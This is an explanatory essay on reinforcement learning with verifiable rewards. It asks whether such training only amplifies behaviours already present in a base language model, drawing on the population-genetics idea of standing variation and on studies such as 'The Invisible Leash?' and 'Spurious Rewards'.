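# Does reinforcement learning only amplify what a language model already does? Base-model behaviour as standing variation

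## What is standing variation, and what would correspond to it in a language model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and an update to the model's weights makes the right ones more likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, trace the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Such training can raise a model's mathematics scores considerably, but researchers disagree about where the gain comes from. Because the model itself writes every answer that earns a reward, some conclude that the training only makes existing behaviours more common. Others report that trained models solve problems that the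 starting model could not and show skills that it lacked.

Biologists have long asked whether a population adapts to a new environment through genes that a few individuals already carried or through mutations that arose after the change. Standing variation means the heritable differences already present in a population when selection begins. In a language model, it corresponds to the behaviours that the model already samples before reinforcement learning. Here, "base model" means the model at that point, even if it has already had some other kind of fine-tuning.

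### Adaptation with and without a wait for mutation

Adaptation is usually faster from existing variants than from new mutations, because selection can act on existing variants from the first generation and they often exist in many copies. A new mutation starts as a single copy (*Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*), which tends to die out by chance even when the mutation is helpful. In a stable population, a single copy of an allele (one version of a gene) that gives its carriers a small advantage *s* survives with a probability of about 2*s*. With an advantage of 1%, it disappears about 98 times in 100.

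Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, compare the two routes by which a population can escape extinction. The environment suddenly worsens, and a population of N₀ individuals begins to shrink by a fraction *r* each generation. One allele can save the population because it adds *s* to its carriers' fitness, where *s* is larger than *r*. This allele has frequency p₀ when the environment changes, and mutation creates new copies at a rate of *u* per individual per generation.

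The comparison comes down to counting copies. The population starts with N₀p₀ copies of the allele. Mutation adds N₀u copies in the first generation, N₀u(1 − r) in the next, and so on, fewer each time because fewer individuals remain to mutate. The series sums to N₀u/r. Each copy, old or new, has the same chance of escaping accidental loss, about 2(s − r), so the route that supplies more copies is the likelier one. Standing variation is the likelier source of rescue when

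p₀ > u/r

that is, when the allele's starting frequency exceeds the mutation rate divided by the rate of decline. Population size and the allele's advantage both drop out. In one set of simulations Orr and Unckless used 10,000 individuals, a decline of a third of a per cent per generation and a mutation rate of one in a million. The threshold is then 3 in 10,000: three copies at the start are worth as much as all the new ones that the population would produce on its way to extinction.

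Rescue by new mutation also takes longer, and the population falls to a lower point before it recovers. The model has only one gene and assumes that the rescuing allele starts out rare, but it shows that the balance between rescue by standing variation and rescue by new mutation depends on history. If the allele was costly before the change, selection will have kept its initial frequency, p₀, low. *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue* notes that useful variants may be missing entirely for this reason.

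Blackgrass, a weed of European cereal fields, is a well-documented case. Many populations now survive herbicides that once killed them. In *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass*, Kersten, Chang and colleagues (2023) sequenced the gene for an enzyme that some of these herbicides attack. Of 27 field populations with resistance mutations in that gene, 23 had at least two different resistant versions of it. The team then simulated 30 generations of spraying, with resistant plants 20 times more likely to survive. In a population of 42,000, resistance came from mutations older than the spraying in 25.5% of runs and from new mutations alone in 4.2%. With 84,000 plants, the figures were 40.3% and 5.7%. New mutations produced little resistance in the first 10 to 15 generations, while some real grass weeds have adapted in three or four. The simulations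 produced fewer independent resistance mutations than the fields contained. Kersten and colleagues suspect that they set the population sizes too low, and larger populations would favour standing variation further.

There is also direct evidence that resistance came before the herbicide. Délye, Deulvot and Chauvel (2013), in *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides*, tested 685 dried blackgrass plants from museum collections and found a resistance allele in one, collected near Bordeaux in 1888, 90 years before the first herbicide of that class went on sale in France. One plant is too few to estimate a frequency reliably, and collectors may have preferred vigorous specimens. Still, one copy among 1,370 (two per plant) is about 7 in 10,000, far more than the roughly one in a billion usually assumed for such an allele.

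New mutations can still matter when a population starts with standing variation. In *The Dynamics of Adaptation to Stress from Standing Genetic Variation*, Ament-Velásquez, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022) kept genetically mixed yeast in four environments for up to 1,000 generations. In three of the four, the largest single gain in fitness came within the first 100 generations. This early gain was 76% of the total in salt and all of it in the stronger of two lithium treatments. The third environment was ethanol, where most populations ended no measurably fitter than their founders. In the weaker lithium treatment, the early gain was only 24% of the total. New mutations reached high frequency in some populations, and some rose just as the frequencies of older variants abruptly changed direction. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments with sexual recombination, reports that standing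 variants respond first and that new mutations are not the main driver of adaptation. A fast early gain is therefore consistent with standing variation, but it does not rule out a later contribution from new mutations.

### Sampling, rewards and the measures of variety

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. A complete answer sampled during training is called a rollout. Yang and colleagues observe that appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the model's token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly when success depends on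 many uncertain choices. A solution that needs ten correct steps, each with a 60% chance, turns up in about 0.6% of rollouts.

RLVR gives the finished rollout a reward, commonly 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Intermediate steps earn nothing. In its simplest form the update follows

∇J = average over rollouts *y* of R(y) · ∇ log P(y | x)

where *J* is the expected reward, *x* the problem, R(y) the reward, and ∇ log P(y | x) the direction in which a change of weights most increases the log-probability of the rollout *y*. A rewarded rollout pushes the weights towards producing it again. An unrewarded one has no effect in this version, though practical methods subtract a baseline so that wrong answers become less likely.

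Two quantities describe how varied the rollouts are. Temperature, written τ, is a setting of the sampling program. The model gives each token *v* a score z_v, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w/τ)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 2. At τ = 1, the leading token has a probability of 88%. Halving the temperature raises this to 98%, and doubling it lowers it to 73%. The tokens' order by probability never changes, and at any temperature above zero every token keeps some probability.

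Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ_v P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the two-token example, it is 0.09 at τ = 0.5, 0.37 at τ = 1 and 0.58 at τ = 2. The maximum, when both tokens are equally likely, is 0.69 (all values use natural logarithms). Entropy can fall during training even if the temperature stays fixed, because the updates push the tokens' scores further apart. Some training recipes therefore add an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards spread-out probabilities. Temperature and the entropy bonus both affect variety, but that alone is not a reason to equate either with a mutation rate.

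Rare behaviour shows up only under repeated sampling. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts.

A higher average benchmark score at one attempt doesn't guarantee a higher score at many, because the average doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. For example, one model might solve each of 100 problems with a probability of 0.01, while another always solves one of them and never the other 99. Both score 1% with a single attempt per problem. With 256 attempts per problem, the first scores about 92%, while the second still scores 1%.

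### The proposed correspondence

Selection multiplies the frequencies of existing variants. If carriers of an allele leave 1 + s offspring for each one left by non-carriers, an allele at frequency *p* moves to p(1 + s)/(1 + ps) in the next generation. If s is positive, a rare variant becomes more common, but selection can't introduce one that is absent. The analogy is attractive because training that makes rewarded rollouts more likely seems to work in much the same way.

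| In a population | In RLVR | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Variants present when selection begins | Behaviours that the base model samples | Fair, though behaviours lack the sharp boundaries of alleles |
| Fitness | Reward | Fair, though people write the rule for the reward |
| Allele frequency | Probability of the behaviour in a rollout | Close for a single prompt; the probability differs between prompts |
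| Mutation | Whatever brings in new behaviour | Unsettled; candidates include chance draws of rare tokens and side effects of weight updates |

The most obvious problem with the table is that one model is not a population. A single set of weights produces all the rollouts, and the rollouts leave no offspring. The training program uses them for an update or two and then samples new ones. An allele can be lost by chance when its last carrier dies without offspring, but a behaviour that happens to be missing from one batch of rollouts is not lost, because the weights still give it some probability.

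Those shared weights cause another, probably more serious difficulty, because a gradient update computed from one rollout also changes the probabilities of answers that the model never sampled. If training rewards a useful trick in one algebra problem, the model may become more likely to try it in a geometry problem where it almost never did before. It may also become worse at something unrelated. The formula for selection leaves out these side effects, because a resistant blackgrass plant does not alter its neighbours' genes. If experiments show that the side effects are large and helpful, training has a source of new behaviour that is neither standing variation nor random mutation.

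Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats gradient descent within a single training run as "developmental optimisation", comparable to the growth of one organism. On this view, selection acts among whole trained models and their lineages, which developers copy, modify, deploy, distil into successors or abandon, and fitness is performance across many benchmarks. Dalla Riva's own table of correspondences lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a relative of RLVR, under mutation, as one of the ways a descendant comes to differ from its parent. This kind of training, which the table above treats as selection, is therefore a source of variation in Dalla Riva's account.

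The argument concerns gradient descent in general and does not discuss RLVR. It is strongest against borrowing theorems from population genetics, because results such as Price's equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes under selection, apply to a population of things that reproduce. One can still call the base model's sampled behaviours its standing variation and measure what happens to them during training, without assuming that training follows the same laws.

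### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Reinforcement learning only amplifies" can mean that training starts from sampled behaviour, that training never leaves the base model's support, or that training adds no useful ability. People on both sides of the debate switch between these claims, although each requires different evidence.

Training starts from sampled behaviour almost by construction. The update formula averages over the model's own rollouts, and a problem on which no rollout earns a reward gives no direct push towards its solution. The exceptions are recipes that mix in solutions from elsewhere. But the claim describes only the start of training, because the rollouts come from a changed model after the first update and may come from a very different one after a thousand.

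The support of a model is the set of answers to which it gives non-zero probability. The temperature formula gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text is in the support, including gibberish, unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens. The claim that training never leaves the base model's support is therefore almost uninformative if taken literally. It becomes informative when it is about practical support, meaning the answers likely to appear within a stated number of samples. An answer with a probability of one in a million is outside practical support at 256 samples and well inside it at ten million, so a finding that training did or did not leave the support means little without the number of samples. The distinction between standing and new variation is similarly blurred in very large populations. In fruit flies, according to *Evidence that Adaptation in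 Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, virtually every mutation at a single site exists somewhere in the population at any given time. The same is not true of combinations of mutations, and selection can carry a population far beyond the range of its founders, as a long experiment with maize showed.

Whether training adds useful ability depends on what the user can do with the model. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 90%, and the base model would have found the answer somewhere in 256 attempts. Practical support has not grown, but training has still produced a working tool for someone who has only one attempt, or who cannot tell the right answer from the 255 others. A change in frequency can also matter a great deal in blackgrass. A plant carrying a resistance allele was growing near Bordeaux in 1888, when the allele made no difference to any farmer. Resistant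 blackgrass now costs farmers in England about £0.4 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by Kersten and colleagues.

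## Why would rewards for outcomes act only on what the model already samples?

Training starts from sampled behaviour because of the way the expected reward depends on the model's weights. For one problem *x*, the expected reward is a sum over every possible answer *y*:

J = Σ_y P(y | x) · R(y)

The rewards are fixed, so a change of weights can affect J only through the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

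∇J = Σ_y P(y | x) · R(y) · ∇ log P(y | x)

This is the average over rollouts again, written as a sum. The limit comes from the factor P(y | x). A correct answer affects the weights in proportion to how often the model already produces it, so an answer that is a thousand times rarer has, other things being equal, a thousandth of the effect. A training program also can't sum over all possible texts, so it estimates the sum from a few rollouts, which usually don't include a rare answer.

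### Groups in which every rollout fails

Practical methods subtract a baseline from the reward and call the difference the advantage. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, a baseline that doesn't depend on the rollout leaves the average gradient unchanged, while making the estimate less noisy. In one approach that Yang and colleagues describe, a second learned function supplies the baseline by predicting the reward from a partial answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek used for R1, needs no such function. The program samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and gives rollout *i* the advantage

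A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

where r_i is the reward of that rollout. The advantage replaces the reward in the update, so a positive value pushes the weights towards the rollout and a negative value pushes them away. Since only the final answer earns a reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, including the sound steps of a solution that went wrong at the end.

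Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. With four correct rollouts, the advantages are +1 and −1. A lone success on a hard problem is therefore reinforced more strongly than one success among several.

If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The problem then contributes no reward signal to the update, and the same happens when all eight succeed. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that a group of failures neither rewards the wrong answers nor helps the correct one.

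The chance that a group contains at least one success is pass@k with k = G. For groups of eight:

| Chance of success per rollout | Groups with at least one success | Average number of groups until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 125,000 |

With groups of 8, a run that returned to a problem ten times would draw 80 rollouts. If each rollout had probability p = 0.001 of being correct, all 80 would fail 92% of the time. The chance of at least one success in a group grows roughly in proportion to group size, from 0.8% with 8 rollouts to 6.2% with 64. Some methods learn from groups in which every rollout fails, but plain GRPO does not.

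### The optimum with unlimited samples

Finite sampling is only part of the story, because many recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model π and a base model q, this is

KL(π ‖ q) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/q(y))

The distance between the two models is zero when they agree and grows as they diverge. The training objective is the expected reward minus β times this distance, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

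One can find the best possible π by treating the probability of each answer as a free variable. Adding a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and setting the derivative to zero, gives

R(y) − β · (log(π(y)/q(y)) + 1) − λ = 0

and therefore

π*(y) = q(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The optimum is the base model's own distribution, tilted towards reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct rollout gets the same factor, exp(1/β), so the formula also works for their combined probability. If the base model solves a problem with probability *p*, the optimum solves it with probability

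p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which raises a correct answer's probability from 0.1% to about 96%. If the probability starts at one in a billion, the same factor raises it to only about 0.002%, so most sets of 256 attempts would still not include the answer. A probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the factor.

This is the same formula as for selection on a single allele, with exp(1/β) in place of 1 + s. The tilt at β = 0.1 changes a behaviour's frequency as much as about 1,000 generations of selection would change the frequency of an allele with a 1% advantage. The comparison between RLVR and selection on standing variation therefore holds mathematically when each problem is treated separately and the calculation is exact.

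The optimum still does not set a firm limit on how probable a rare answer can become. At β = 0.04 the factor is about 72 billion, enough to raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer to 98.6%, and some recipes drop the penalty. Zhou notes that the exact optimum amplifies any correct answer with a non-zero probability. If training fails to do this, the cause must be how it approximates that optimum from finite samples.

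### The support theorem in *The Invisible Leash?*

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. For a model that starts as the base model and learns by standard gradient updates from its own rollouts, they state that

support of the trained model ⊆ support of the base model

The proof goes one update at a time. The trained model starts as a copy of the base model. If a correct answer has a probability of zero before an update, the model never samples it, so it contributes nothing to the gradient and its probability is still zero afterwards. The same argument applies to every later update. It follows that, as the number of attempts k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's.

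Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. They therefore use practical support, which covers only answers whose probability is above a threshold set by the number of samples. If a correct answer doesn't appear in *k* samples, its probability is below about 3/*k*, with 95% confidence. For 8,192 samples, that is about 1 in 2,700.

They tested the idea on ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. Its base model was already a reasoning model, fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. With 8,192 attempts per problem on two sets of mathematics and science problems (Minerva and OlympiadBench), the trained model solved three problems that the base model had missed and failed on 48 that it had solved. With 2,048 attempts on factual questions (SimpleQA) and university science problems (SciBench),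 it gained 13 problems and lost 48. Chance explains some of these changes, since an answer with a probability of 1 in 8,192 appears in only 63% of runs of 8,192 attempts. But chance would produce gains as readily as losses, so it can't account for the imbalance.

A later version of the paper covers more models, and losses outnumber gains for every model. Wu and colleagues conclude that current RLVR improves precision but rarely discovers anything new. The comparison changes, however, when we account for how few problems the base models had left to solve. ProRL's base model, for example, already solved 92.7% of OlympiadBench within 8,192 attempts. The next table therefore divides gains by the number of problems each base model missed, and losses by the number it solved.

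| Trained model | Gained, of those the base model missed | Lost, of those the base model solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, second version | 48 of 841 (5.7%) | 175 of 2,563 (6.8%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 of 633 (4.4%) | 56 of 2,771 (2.0%) |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 of 633 (4.1%) | 86 of 2,771 (3.1%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 of 509 (1.6%) | 23 of 2,441 (0.9%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 of 453 (3.5%) | 23 of 2,497 (0.9%) |
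| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 83 of 682 (12.2%) | 104 of 865 (12.0%) |

By this measure, gains are more frequent than losses in every model except ProRL, although the difference for OLMo is negligible. The net loss of solved problems still matters to anyone who plans to sample thousands of times. But training "rarely discovers" new solutions partly because the base models could already solve nearly all the benchmark problems. Wu and colleagues also found a few puzzles, including one that involved colouring a graph with 20 vertices, on which the trained model was almost perfect while the base model struggled even with very many attempts.

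The theorem itself explains little of this. It rules out gains of one kind and has no bearing on losses.

### Does the theorem apply to real models?

If support is taken literally, both models' support includes every text, so the theorem is trivially true. The corollary is also trivial. If both models have any chance of success, pass@k approaches 1 for both as the number of attempts grows without limit, which reduces the corollary to 1 ≤ 1.

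The sampling program can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues evaluated their models with a setting called top-p at 0.95, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the sampler never picks the second. If a training run used the same setting, its rollouts could never contain that token at that point. The proof would still have a gap, because it assumes that an update can't affect an answer that contributed nothing to it, but updates from other rollouts can raise the excluded token's probability above the cut-off.

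Wu and colleagues define support over complete texts, but the experiments count solved problems and so measure the combined probability of all the texts that end in the right answer. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. No particular text of that length would pass a threshold of 1 in 2,700 in either model, but the combined probability can. The experiments don't show whether the trained model reaches its answers by a method that the base model would ever use.

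### One update and a thousand

The rollouts for the second update come from a model that the first has already changed. Wu and colleagues do give a bound for a single update. If the base model gives an answer a probability of at most *c*, and the current model is within a KL divergence δ of the base model, then the next update (without added exploration) can raise the answer to at most

exp(1/β) · (c + √(2δ))

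When the model has barely moved, δ is close to zero and the bound can be tight. But at δ = 0.01, the square root is already 0.14, so the bound allows a probability of 14% or more for an answer that the base model almost never gives.

Wu and colleagues also offer a theorem about practical support over a whole training run. An answer below the threshold isn't sampled, so it receives no reward. Its probability can rise only when penalties on wrong answers shift probability to other answers. K updates with step size η can multiply the probability of a T-token answer by at most exp(2ηTK). They argue that a vanishingly small probability stays vanishingly small when multiplied by any finite factor.

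That is true in the limit, but real thresholds are fixed numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer has 1,000 tokens and training makes 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.00001. The bound then allows the answer's probability to grow by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million, so an answer that began at one in a billion could reach 49%. Real training may come nowhere near that, but such a loose bound does not keep the trained model inside the base model's practical support, and the gains in the table show that trained models do leave it.

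Repeated updates can move a model far from its original behaviour because each success makes further successes more likely. Suppose a problem starts at p = 0.001, where fewer than one group in a hundred contains a correct rollout. If training on related problems raises this to 0.01, about one group in 13 gives a signal. At 0.1 more than half do, and direct reward can then raise the probability further. The model at each stage can sample what it needs to reach the next, even if the base model would be very unlikely to produce the final behaviour in a realistic number of attempts. However, this requires something other than direct reward to raise the probability at the start.

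### Answers that no rollout contained

Shared weights can provide that lift. The clearest demonstration among these sources is *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on four unfamiliar algebraic systems. Each of the 12,800 training exercises needed a single operation, while the 800 test problems needed two to five in sequence. No training rollout answered a multi-step problem, so the models never received direct reward for solving one. If updates affected only the answers a model had sampled, performance on the test problems should not have changed.

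Training moved some of the multi-step problems from apparently unsolvable to reliably solvable. Wang and colleagues explain this by the way success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five independent steps 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training on single steps raises their success rate to 70%, the model completes the chain 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, of the time. In their experiments, the correlation between the product of the single-step success rates and success on whole problems ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. The lower figure suggests that the steps are not always independent, or that chaining them adds some difficulty.

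Wang and colleagues call the result a genuinely new capability, but whether it counts as new depends on the number of attempts. They treat a model as incapable if it never succeeds in 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would usually fail all 128, yet it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,230. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training creates answers from nothing, but much better evidence against the idea that training can only amplify answers that it has sampled and rewarded.

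The side effects of shared weights can also be harmful. Wang and colleagues found that training made some skills worse, including some single-step ones, while average reward rose. Zhou proposes a similar explanation for lost solutions. While every group of attempts at a hard problem fails, updates from easier problems still change the shared weights, and may make the rare correct solution even rarer before the model ever samples it. In Zhou's simplified model, training eventually settles on either the correct or the incorrect family of answers. For a problem with an initial success rate of 1%, settling on the incorrect family would reduce pass@256 from 92% to zero. Zhou does not claim that GRPO must behave this way.

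At the exact optimum, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, so correct answers keep their relative proportions. Z can't be larger than exp(1/β), so the factor is at least 1 and no correct answer becomes less likely. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the tilt itself may reduce the probability of rare correct answers. ProRL's loss of 48 problems on Minerva and OlympiadBench must therefore have another cause, and the obvious candidates are finite samples and shared weights.

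"Reinforcement learning only amplifies" can mean three things, and the derivation supports only the claim that training starts from sampled behaviour. Neither theorem settles whether training stays within the base model's practical support, which is an empirical question about a given model, training run and number of samples. The derivation also does not support the claim that training adds no useful ability, since even the exact optimum can turn a rare success into a reliable one.

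## Do the gains depend on checking and backtracking habits already in the base model?

If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model already does, models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two models with about three billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both had been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

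The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Solving it takes little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

Gandhi and colleagues trained both models for 250 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a second learned function as the baseline. They sampled four rollouts per puzzle and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. The two models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

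### Four habits and how to count them

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four habits that people also use on hard problems:

- Verification: checking an intermediate result, for example against the target.
- Backtracking: noticing that an approach has failed and trying another.
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining: working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides it.

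A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the distinct instances of each habit in each rollout. Before training, Qwen used all four habits far more than Llama did. Qwen verified and backtracked more as its score rose, while Llama did little of either at any stage. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B generally used the habits more than the small Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

These counts rely on a judge that looks for explicit wording, so they can miss checks the model doesn't write out. Late in training, for example, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until something worked.

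A low count also doesn't mean that a habit is absent. The run had 250 steps, each with 256 puzzles and four rollouts per puzzle, so it produced about 256,000 rollouts. A habit that appeared in one rollout in 1,000 would have appeared about 256 times, though only some of those rollouts would have earned a reward. Llama may have had the habits as rare variants that 250 steps were too few to amplify.

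### Giving Llama the habits

Qwen and Llama differ in much more than these habits, so comparing them can't show what caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the habits directly by briefly fine-tuning each model on examples before reinforcement learning, a step called priming. This is closer to bringing in carriers of a trait from another population than to waiting for a mutation.

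Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples by solving 1,200 puzzles in each of five styles. One style used all four habits, one used only backtracking, and the other three paired backtracking with one other habit. The instructions for each style ruled out any other habits. Fine-tuning made five passes over 1,000 examples from each set. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

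Priming also gives the model practice at Countdown and at writing longer answers, and the model may learn from Claude's correct solutions. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these effects explain the gain by priming models with other sets of examples. In one set, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) was empty. In another, it consisted of placeholder tokens and was as long as the solutions with all four habits. Llama still finished at only about 30–35% with either set, so neither practice with the puzzle nor extra length explains the gain. The empty chains harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had.

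Another set contained only wrong solutions from Claude that still showed the four habits. Llama did just as well after priming with these as after priming with correct solutions, so it was unlikely to be learning right answers. But a wrong solution can still contain sound arithmetic and a sensible order of attempts, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the habits from the effect of everything else Claude does well.

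The effect of reinforcement learning on a primed habit depended on which other habits the model started with. When Llama was primed with all four, training strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of the weakened habits persisted when it was paired only with backtracking. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that the reward applies to the whole answer, so a habit that contributes nothing can still be reinforced if it appears alongside one that does. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a neutral allele spreads because it sits near a beneficial one.

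None of the priming sets contained ordinary step-by-step reasoning without backtracking, so the first experiment can't show whether any coherent reasoning would have helped more than placeholder tokens. A second experiment partly addresses this using OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents. Gandhi and colleagues built one set from documents that showed these habits and a control set from documents that barely did. Another model, Qwen-2.5-32B, rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set had 8.3 million tokens.

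Llama continued its pretraining on one set or the other and then went through the usual reinforcement learning. With the enriched set it did about as well as Qwen, while with the control set it improved only a little. This is better evidence for the habits than the Countdown priming, because both sets had mathematical content, the same format and the same rewriting model. However, only the rewriting instructions for the enriched set explicitly called for the habits. The experiment therefore shows that text rich in these habits prepares Llama for reinforcement learning, but not that selecting suitable web pages would be enough.

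### Which pretraining format takes over?

Habits are difficult to trace to their origin when developers don't publish their pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The data included up to three sets of worked mathematics problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. Each set has recognisable features, so the team could match a rollout to the data it resembled.

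They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Within the first pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model previously trained on all three sets was writing almost all its answers in the TinyGSM style. Accuracy rose most during this switch, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training.

In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the answer style that took over was the one with the highest accuracy at the start. It was not always the most common one. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and TinyGSM took over. They then pretrained a new model with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1. It started with a similar mix, and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 took over and overall accuracy fell. They treat this second result as a failure of training.

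Which style came to dominate also depended on model size. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same three datasets, shifted towards ordinary language, which was its rarest style at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because the larger model was more capable of answering in words. If so, initial accuracy is a poor measure of a style's fitness, because a style that improves quickly during training can overtake one that starts out more accurate.

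These takeovers literally amplify standing variation, since every winning style came from the pretraining data. But at the optimum with unlimited samples, a model that gave correct answers in three styles would keep using all three. A tenfold stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in ordinary language, with about the same single-attempt accuracy and no drop in pass@64.

Training also did more than choose between styles. A small model pretrained only on TinyGSM still became more accurate, and its answers followed that set's conventions more closely. The 1-billion-parameter models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, although their reinforcement learning used only GSM8K. With all three sets in the pretraining mixture, the score rose from 33.4% to 43.8%. With TinyGSM as the only set of worked problems, the model had no rival solution style to switch away from,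 and its score still rose from 4.8% to 9.6%.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If the useful behaviour is already common in the base model, even a bad reward might bring it out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

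| Reward | Which rollouts earn it | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those with the right answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's commonest answer before training | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | Those that match a particular wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 points |
| Random | Half of them, by chance | 21.4 points |
| Format | Those that put any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

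The random reward contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. In other model families, namely Llama 3 and OLMo 2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), random and wrong rewards almost never helped and sometimes made the models worse.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. The rest must have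 come from other changes. Shao and colleagues mention, for example, that the model repeated itself less.

They also changed the habit directly. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. In another test, they gave no reward to rollouts containing Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward for correct answers still helped, and so did the wrong-answer reward, although it helped less on the harder benchmarks.

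The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem. It used code in 92.2% of its answers, but was right more often without it (61.5%, compared with 39.9%). Successful training made it use code less, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems where it switched away from code. The better strategy was rare at first, and training made it common, much as natural selection does with a rare beneficial allele.

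#### Why would random rewards have any direction?

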